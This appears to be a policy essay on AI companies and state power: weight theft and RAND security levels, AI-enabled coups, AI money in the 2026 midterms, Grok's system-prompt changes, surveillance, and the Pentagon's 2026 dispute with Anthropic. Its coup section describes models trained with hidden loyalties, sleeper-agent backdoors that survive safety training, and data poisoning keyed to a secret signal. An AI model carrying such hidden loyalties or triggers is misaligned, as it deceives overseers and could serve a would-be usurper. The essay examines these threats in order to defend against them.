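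Ownership makes a large difference here. Alphabet and Microsoft could support a loss-making AI business for years with profits from advertising or software. Anthropic has to pay for its enormous computing commitments with sales revenue or investors' money. Founder control matters more for sudden policy changes, such as a decision by Musk to change what Grok does. Dispersed shareholders could not easily impose a change overnight, but they might insist on ending an unprofitable government service.

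For ordinary outages, an agency's own preparations matter much more than the structure of the company's board. An agency can keep working through a failure at any company if it tests a second model every few months, keeps its instructions and records in a form it can move, and knows how to do urgent work by hand.

### Protecting model weights from theft

A government that chooses its suppliers carefully may still lose its advantage if a rival steals a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack them, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop.

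| RAND level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

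Encryption protects weights in storage, but chips ordinarily need them unencrypted to run the model, so a company has to protect every machine that runs it. RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, using chips that keep data encrypted until it is inside a protected area, and hiring outside teams to attempt a theft. Level 5 would require much more, including isolated networks for research and specially designed hardware. RAND expected that reaching it would take companies years of work and probably require help from national security agencies.

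Limiting outgoing data is one of the more practical defences against the theft of model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the machines holding it can send out only one megabyte a second, copying it takes a million seconds, or more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. The limit cannot be zero because customers need answers, and a thief could slowly copy the weights out by hiding them among those answers.

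Known thefts have needed less skill than this. Meta gave researchers the weights of its first Llama model in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese firms. He did not take model weights. He pasted material from the files into notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs to a personal account.

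Companies disclose little about how well they would resist an attack by a state. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale because it uses the same levels. It recommended about level 2 for models that give substantial help to cyber attackers and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but a recommendation does not prove that the protection exists. When Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025, it listed more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data, but the standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. OpenAI also tightened its controls that year, and the Financial Times reported that it kept some technology on offline computers.

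In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had "tightened security around our most capable models", but they did not specify a security level or name an outside inspector. Amodei had also cited the security of model weights as a reason for delaying Anthropic's next model, which suggests that the company was not satisfied with its existing protection. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the cryptography research, and notes that the laboratories are responsible for their own security. The discoveries might make theft easier, because companies protect data moving between machines with some of the same kinds of cryptography that the research concerns.

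People disagree about how much security is worth its drawbacks. Strict isolation slows research, which puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals do without it. Security clearances would exclude many foreign staff. If Chinese developers are only about three months behind, as one of the Reuters sources said, a stolen model would save them little time unless it let them automate their own research. But a spy who stayed at the company could do other harm besides copying weights, such as altering training data so that a future model misbehaved on a secret signal.

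A board can help by giving the head of security a budget that product managers cannot cut, direct access to directors and the right to delay a launch. It also needs to decide in advance when managers must report a breach outside the company. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, and The New York Times later reported that executives told staff and the board but not the FBI, because they thought the hacker had no link to a foreign government. Better information for the board would not have changed whom the company told, because the directors already knew about the breach.

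Founder control and mission trusts have little effect on the attack itself. A determined state can target a chip supplier, a cloud company or an employee's family, and Anthropic's weights have to run in data centres that its directors do not control. Even a cautious company would probably need a government's intelligence about attackers to reach level 5, and the agency that provided it could learn enough about the company's systems to get into them.

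## How company power affects elections, civil liberties and checks on government

An intelligence agency that helps guard a developer's systems could later use them against its own country's citizens. It is less likely to get away with this in a resilient democracy, where voters can remove leaders at elections, officials can refuse unlawful orders, governments obey the courts, and citizens can organise without being watched.

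South Korea needed all of these protections after 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. The soldiers held back, protesters gathered outside, and 190 lawmakers got in and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him the following April, and the opposition won the election in June. Yoon failed largely because many people whose cooperation he needed refused to help him.

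### AI-enabled seizure of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize power or refuse to give it up, including in an established democracy. AXRP's podcast interview about the report, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), starts with how people stage coups without AI.

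Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI replaces most of them and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance that nobody exposes it rises to about 82%. Real people influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much a plot's need for many people protects a state.

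Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could weaken that protection. The most direct is for a head of government or a general to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader, even when ordered to move against a parliament.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A developer's chief executive, or an insider with enough access, might train a model to serve one person's interests while behaving normally in tests. An army or ministry could then buy the model without knowing whom it served. Because developers increasingly use models to help build new ones, a hidden loyalty could spread through several generations of models.

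The remaining danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few people at a company or in a government might have the only models that surpass human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. This would give them the equivalent of a huge expert staff, while their opponents would have only weaker models.

The argument assumes that AI will match or surpass the best people at the tasks that matter for taking power, and that whoever controls a system can make it obey. Each route to power also depends on an assumption of its own. Replacing soldiers and officials requires a state to give their jobs to machines, hidden loyalties must go undetected, and exclusive access must last long enough for someone to use it. If one of these three assumptions is wrong, the other routes could still be open.

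The report proposes that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developers' own executives, and that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that governments require official AI systems to follow the law instead of one leader's wishes, and buy systems for critical work from several suppliers. Developers would share their strongest capabilities with several institutions, so that no small group has them alone. According to the report, even powerful people have reason to agree to these safeguards now, because without them a rival might be the one to benefit.

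Checking a model for hidden loyalties is possible but difficult. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's hidden aim. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question it failed. An army that buys a model should therefore ask to examine its weights and training data as well as test its answers. But a real plotter would probably hide or falsify the training data, which the researchers did not do.

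### Objections to the argument

No army is close to replacing most of its soldiers, so many people find the scenario remote. Davidson and his co-authors can reply that military competition will push governments to automate, and that safeguards are easier to adopt before anyone has an interest in blocking them. A leader might need to replace only the people most likely to refuse. Clerical and analytical work is much easier to automate than soldiering, so civil servants' power to obstruct an unlawful plan will probably weaken long before soldiers' does.

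Competition is another reason for doubt, since a plotter's lead over rival developers might last only a few months. But even a short lead could matter a lot if AI greatly accelerated its own development. Rivals may also find it hard to tell that they are behind when a company keeps its best model to itself.

A more technical objection is that nobody, including a would-be dictator, can yet make a powerful model reliably do what its controller wants. That might discourage a careful plotter, but a reckless one could try anyway, and would have to trust the AI because there would be too few human helpers to supervise it. The AI might then end up in control, which would be no better for the public.

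Wider access to AI models makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives criminals and hostile states more chances to obtain a dangerous model. Developers can reduce this risk by sharing such models only with vetted institutions, such as courts, legislatures and several separate agencies.

Deciding what a model should refuse is harder. During the crisis in Seoul, a model told never to help with a coup would have had to identify the president, and not the lawmakers, as breaking the law. In a disputed election, both sides may claim to be defending the constitution. A short list of forbidden acts, such as detaining legislators or helping to disobey a final court ruling, would cover the clearest cases, but it would do little against a leader who dismantled checks slowly through measures that each had some legal basis.

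### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their leaders can also gain political influence openly by funding election campaigns. In the United States they do this mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies and leading figures at more than $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes money for groups that do not have to disclose their donors, and recipients did not spend all of it on elections.

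The networks disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future wanted light rules and a single national law that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. The table draws on *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups and their results.

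| Network | Main donors | General election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, through an affiliated nonprofit; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
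| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The sums are uncertain. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to the news site NOTUS. Citation Needed, which tracks the disclosure records, puts the network's fundraising at $80.8 million and its spending at $37.6 million. The public record is incomplete because the network's nonprofit arm does not have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a report that more than $30 million passed through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

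AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by election day, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). A different tracker, used by Gage, had counted $72.3 million by 6 November, of which industry-backed groups spent $27.9 million and groups favouring stronger rules spent $44.4 million. The groups favouring stronger rules therefore spent about 60% more, although some of their money also came from people who build frontier models.

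Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who was no more sympathetic to Leading the Future. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation".

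The network then became much more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most the network spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

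The results are weak evidence that AI money decided elections. Public First supported candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won, while most of the Republicans lost. This suggests party mattered more than the network's help in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The perfect record of the two newer groups is also weak evidence, because ten of their eleven targets were Republicans and both groups counted the defeat of the same Ohio senator, Jon Husted.

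Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more of them named other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living.

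Political money can still influence politicians without changing who wins. A donor who supports a candidate in a safe seat may gain access and goodwill, and a legislator who saw millions of dollars spent against Bores may hesitate to write a similar law. Leading the Future copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the industry gets much of its influence from politicians' fear of its money, and that its election losses have reduced that fear.

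The industry's support can also become a liability. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, found 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding such companies to account. One advertisement attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for having the support of an AI super PAC. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI employees.

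Despite the industry's bad year, Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, also lists $65 million in two Meta committees that had been largely inactive. Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure, stricter separation between donors and candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires. Such limits would also apply to Anthropic and its staff. Anthropic barred its donation to a nonprofit from being used in elections, as Sledge notes, but a donation that covers a group's other expenses can free money for campaigning.

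### Who controls an assistant's politics

A developer can also affect voters through its assistant's answers to questions about candidates, laws and wars. The company's choice of training text influences those answers. Staff then write rules on matters such as whether to take sides, and train the model to follow them. The company also includes a system prompt in every conversation, which is a set of instructions that users do not normally see. Retraining a model takes time and involves many people, but one person with the right access can rewrite a system prompt in minutes.

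On 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said that at about 3.15 that morning someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted similar claims.

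This was at least the second such change that year. In February, users had discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor answers around the clock. These measures did not prevent Grok's antisemitic posts in July.

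Users caught both changes quickly because one produced absurd answers and the other appeared in Grok's displayed reasoning. They would find it harder to notice an assistant that described one party's policies a little more warmly. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that a conversation with a model instructed to argue for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. People in an experiment pay closer attention than most voters, and a change of attitude does not always change a vote.

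A small effect could still decide a close election. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about five million. If half of those five million voters had used the same assistant, it could have reversed the result by persuading 5,890 of them, about one in 420, to switch from Biden to Trump.

Governments also try to influence what assistants tell people. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese assistants commonly avoid questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order covers only government purchases, so companies can still offer the public other models. But a developer may find it cheaper to give everyone the model that meets the standard, which is judged by officials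 who work for the president.

Anthropic planned to have a second person review important software. The same kind of review would make it harder to change a system prompt secretly, especially if the company kept a record that neither person could delete. Outside testers can ask an assistant the same political questions every day and look for sudden shifts in its answers. Publishing the system prompt also helps, but it does not reveal bias from training, and outsiders need a way to confirm that the published version is the one in use.

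### Surveillance and private conversations

Watching a whole population used to require an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 150,000 informers in 1989, in a country of 16 million, and still could not read everything it collected. If a model could summarise a day of one person's messages for one cent, summaries for 50 million people would cost $500,000 a day, or about $183 million a year, which many governments could afford. They would still need access to the messages, so laws that restrict access matter more as analysis becomes cheaper.

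AI companies also hold a new kind of private record, because users tell assistants about their health, their politics and their plans to protest. A promise to delete these conversations may not protect users. In May 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve, as evidence, chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The order applied for several months. A government investigating its critics could try to obtain the same records.

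AI companies sometimes monitor their own users to stop them from using AI for surveillance. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently based in China, that had used ChatGPT to help develop a tool for monitoring protests in Western countries. OpenAI had to examine how customers were using its service to find these accounts. A policy against surveillance therefore gives a company a reason to inspect private conversations, and people organising a lawful protest may fear the company as well as the state. A developer could reduce this danger by searching only for specified abuses, deleting other records promptly and requiring a court order before giving the government any conversations.

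### Whether companies should be able to refuse

A company can protect citizens from government overreach by refusing to cooperate. After the attacks of September 2001, the telephone company Qwest reportedly refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order, while several larger companies were said to have cooperated. In 2007 Yahoo challenged a demand for its users' communications in a secret surveillance court. The government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo complied after losing, but its challenge forced the government to justify the demand to judges. Anthropic acted partly on the same idea in 2026 when it refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

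Independent companies can offer this protection because their executives do not owe their jobs to the government. A political leader who cannot give them orders must persuade them, pass a law or find another supplier. The protection matters most when the legislature is weak or the law does not yet address what the technology can do. For example, an agency that buys location data could once have learned little from it, but with a good model it may be able to identify who attended every political meeting in a city.

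The opposing argument is that unelected executives should not block the policies of an elected government. A leader who promised to strengthen the army or deport more migrants may have a mandate and a lawful programme. If a few companies refuse to help, voters may not get what they voted for. Companies could use the same power to obstruct a policy that most civil libertarians would support, such as a tax on technology companies. Executives can also reverse their decisions, as Google's did when they dropped the company's promise not to build AI for weapons, so citizens cannot rely on corporate refusal as they can on a constitutional right.

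A company has a good claim to refuse a government order when the order is unlawful or when officials are avoiding a court that should hear the matter. The government has a good claim to expect compliance when a legislature has openly authorised the work, judges can review it and the company simply dislikes the policy. Many requests fall between these cases because the law is old or unclear. Letting the company win all of these disputes would give its executives too much power, while letting the government win them all would encourage officials to keep the law unclear.

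### Rules that both sides could accept

People on both sides should be able to agree that if a company refuses, it must do so openly. It should never pretend to cooperate while secretly weakening a model, since a model that secretly serves its maker's politics has a hidden loyalty even if the maker means well. The company could publish its limits before it signs a contract and apply them whichever party is in office. Officials would then know what they were buying and could choose another supplier.

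A stricter rule should apply when a company ends a service that a government already depends on. The rule could require six months' notice, so that the company could not use a sudden shutdown to win a political argument. During that time, the company would keep providing the agreed service but would not have to accept new uses. If it believed an existing use was unlawful, it could ask a judge for permission to stop immediately.

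If a government could not find another supplier, it would need a specific law and a judge's order to compel the company. Officials would not be allowed to punish a refusal by threatening an unrelated licence or contract. The company could contest the order through lawyers with security clearances, and the government would publish the number and general purpose of such orders each year. The legislature should define which surveillance uses are forbidden, so that neither a contractor nor the agency doing the surveillance has to decide what "mass surveillance" means.

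Inspectors who answer to the legislature, including its opposition members, could check the records of changes to widely used assistants and to models the government uses. They would look for hidden instructions from either the company or the state, but would not judge which political answers were correct. They would need access to model weights and training data. That access would create another opportunity for theft, so there would have to be few inspectors.

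These rules would slow the response to an emergency. A judge can be on call overnight, but a cyber attack may spread in minutes, so the law might allow an order to take effect at once and expire after 48 hours unless a court approved it. If the government ignored the court, the only remaining check would be any resistance from its own officials and the company's engineers.

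## Government purchasing and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can often influence an AI company through what it buys, without issuing an order. It can write conditions into a contract, decide who may handle classified information, buy from a rival, or bar a company from government work. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 involved all four.

### How a buyer influences its supplier

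In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (which now uses the name Department of War), ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Because the order covered every contract, a developer that disliked the clause could not avoid it by negotiating a different military contract.

Security clearances limit which companies can compete for classified projects. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance. Its models needed separate approval before agencies could use them with sensitive unclassified data. These approvals gave Anthropic a head start over its rivals, but also more to lose in a dispute with the agencies that grant them.

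A buyer with several suppliers can move work to one that accepts its terms. The Pentagon gained that option in July 2025, when it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four developers.

Exclusion is the harshest measure. A federal agency normally has to give a contractor notice and a chance to respond before barring it for misconduct. Officials can exclude a supplier faster and with less explanation if they designate it a supply chain risk, meaning they find that it could compromise national security systems.

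Refusing to buy from a supplier is different from pressing other companies to stop dealing with it. Suppose a police force wants to arm its drones and the manufacturer refuses to allow it. The police can buy drones from someone else. But if the police chief also tells every company with a city contract, even caterers and builders, to stop dealing with the manufacturer, the chief is using public power to damage a private business and needs a law that allows it. In the United States, even a refusal to buy can be illegal if its purpose is to punish a contractor for criticising the government.

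### The contract and Anthropic's two limits

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in detail, based largely on facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. Anthropic's July 2025 contract was for two years.

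Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human deciding on each target.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude, or alter or switch off a model already running on military systems. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block an answer. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic might never have found out. If Anthropic had found out, it could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model. Anthropic has much more control over its public service,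 as the shutdown after the June 2026 export order showed.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law predated what AI could do with Americans' data.

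The two positions differ most clearly where the law is permissive. An agency might buy phone-location records instead of getting a warrant, and use a model to list everyone who visited a mosque, a union office or a gun shop. An "all lawful uses" clause would allow both if a court would allow them, whereas Anthropic could object that its contract forbade mass surveillance. For autonomous weapons, the main American rule is a Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The clause therefore lets the Pentagon set the limits where Congress and the courts have not.

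### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

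Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that "no contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

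Read literally, Hegseth's post would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. It could also have seriously harmed Anthropic, which rents most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, because both are military contractors.

The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." Agencies with no military role, including the housing finance regulator, had already stopped doing business with Anthropic. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

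Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The Pentagon contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times that amount. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, but it could not afford to lose all the customers that also wanted to sell to the Pentagon.

### Two statutes and two courts

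The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared foreign enemies would tamper with imported technology. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that run weapons or handle intelligence. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers a much wider range of information technology.

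The law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* compares what the two laws mean for contractors. Suppose a contractor's programmer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a military system. Government lawyers agreed that the 2010 law would not prohibit this. The 2018 law might, because the purchasing rules that implement it forbid contractors to use an excluded product "as part of the performance" of a covered contract, even if they never deliver the product to the government. A contractor that discovers such use must report it within three business days and submit a plan to reduce the risk within ten.

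Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under the 2018 law. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in that court to challenge its designation under that law and one in San Francisco to challenge the government's other actions.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | National security systems | A wide range of information technology |
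| Possible saboteur | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Interim result | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco concluded in March that Anthropic would probably win. She suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the 2010 law until she could decide the case. Her order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

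In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, basing its decision on which side would suffer more in the meantime rather than on Anthropic's chances of winning. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. Jones Walker, another law firm, notes that the judges called the questions in the case "novel and difficult" and asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

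The two interim results are less contradictory than they look, because Lin had already suspended the measures that threatened Anthropic's wider business, leaving less harm for the D.C. Circuit to weigh. But the court may have overestimated the burden on the military. As National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* points out, suspending the designation would not have forced the government to use Claude.

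### The August judgment

On 27 August Lin issued her final judgment and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The most important was that the government had retaliated against the company for speech protected by the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

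Lin found ample evidence of motive in the government's statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a memo that the company's risk level had risen partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this because the two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and granted clearances. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, so accepting the terms would not have removed the supposed danger.

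The government had a better argument on timing. Anthropic had campaigned publicly for AI safety for years without being punished, and the measures came only after it refused the contract terms, so the refusal was surely one of the causes. But the government had to prove that the refusal alone would have led to measures this severe, and a dispute over contract terms does not explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude.

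Anthropic also won on due process grounds under the Fifth Amendment. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, and should have given it notice and a chance to respond first unless there was an emergency. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. A chance to respond could have made a difference. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to do so. The government later stopped defending that part of the memo. Hegseth had also instructed Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, which was hard to reconcile with an emergency.

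The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin found that the 2010 law covered covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth had told Congress that no milder measure would work but had not discussed any, although the law required him to. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

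Lin also found the designation arbitrary because the reasons given did not fit the evidence. Michael had written his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, then warned instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Michael's email about being close to a deal made it even harder to believe that he considered Anthropic a saboteur. On a related claim, Lin ruled that the Pentagon and eight other agencies had acted unlawfully by ordering their staff to stop using Anthropic's products.

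The government won on a few points. Lin dismissed the claim against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, because they had not clearly made a final decision. She dismissed all the claims against four other bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, because they had taken no part. She also rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had no power at all to order agencies to stop using a company's products. A future president may therefore be able to give such an order for a legitimate reason and after a fair process.

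Lin cancelled the designation under the 2010 law and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the orders. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The designation that survived

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk. Katsas considered it the secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology. Judge Neomi Rao agreed with him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

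The two rulings may differ partly because the laws they concern are worded differently. Lin relied on the word "adversary", which is not in the 2018 law's definition. She also had to judge the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. But the courts do disagree about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had not violated Anthropic's rights to free speech or due process, although both designations arose from the same dispute and rested on much of the same reasoning.

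On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also objects that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

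The government had appealed Lin's March order in California, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused that appeal to wait for the ruling in Washington. It was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company to have received such a designation.

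For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies cannot enforce the president's ban, and contractors can use Claude in the rest of their business, though some may drop it anyway. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A large contractor may find it cheaper to ban Claude throughout the company than to prove that nobody used it on a military project. A legally narrow designation can thus have some of the same effect as the wider ban that Lin struck down.

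### Whether a supplier should be able to set limits

The Pentagon has good reason to reject a supplier's limits on military operations. Elected leaders and Congress, not a company's executives, are responsible for how the country fights. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If a swarm of drones were approaching a ship and only an automatic response would be fast enough, the captain would not have time to call the company.

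Anthropic could not have stopped the captain from using Claude. But the limit would still have mattered, because military lawyers are unlikely to approve a plan that depends on breaking a contract. The Pentagon would have had to keep Claude out of that system or negotiate an exception in advance. The limit therefore constrained planning, but it did not give Anthropic the "veto power" that Hegseth described.

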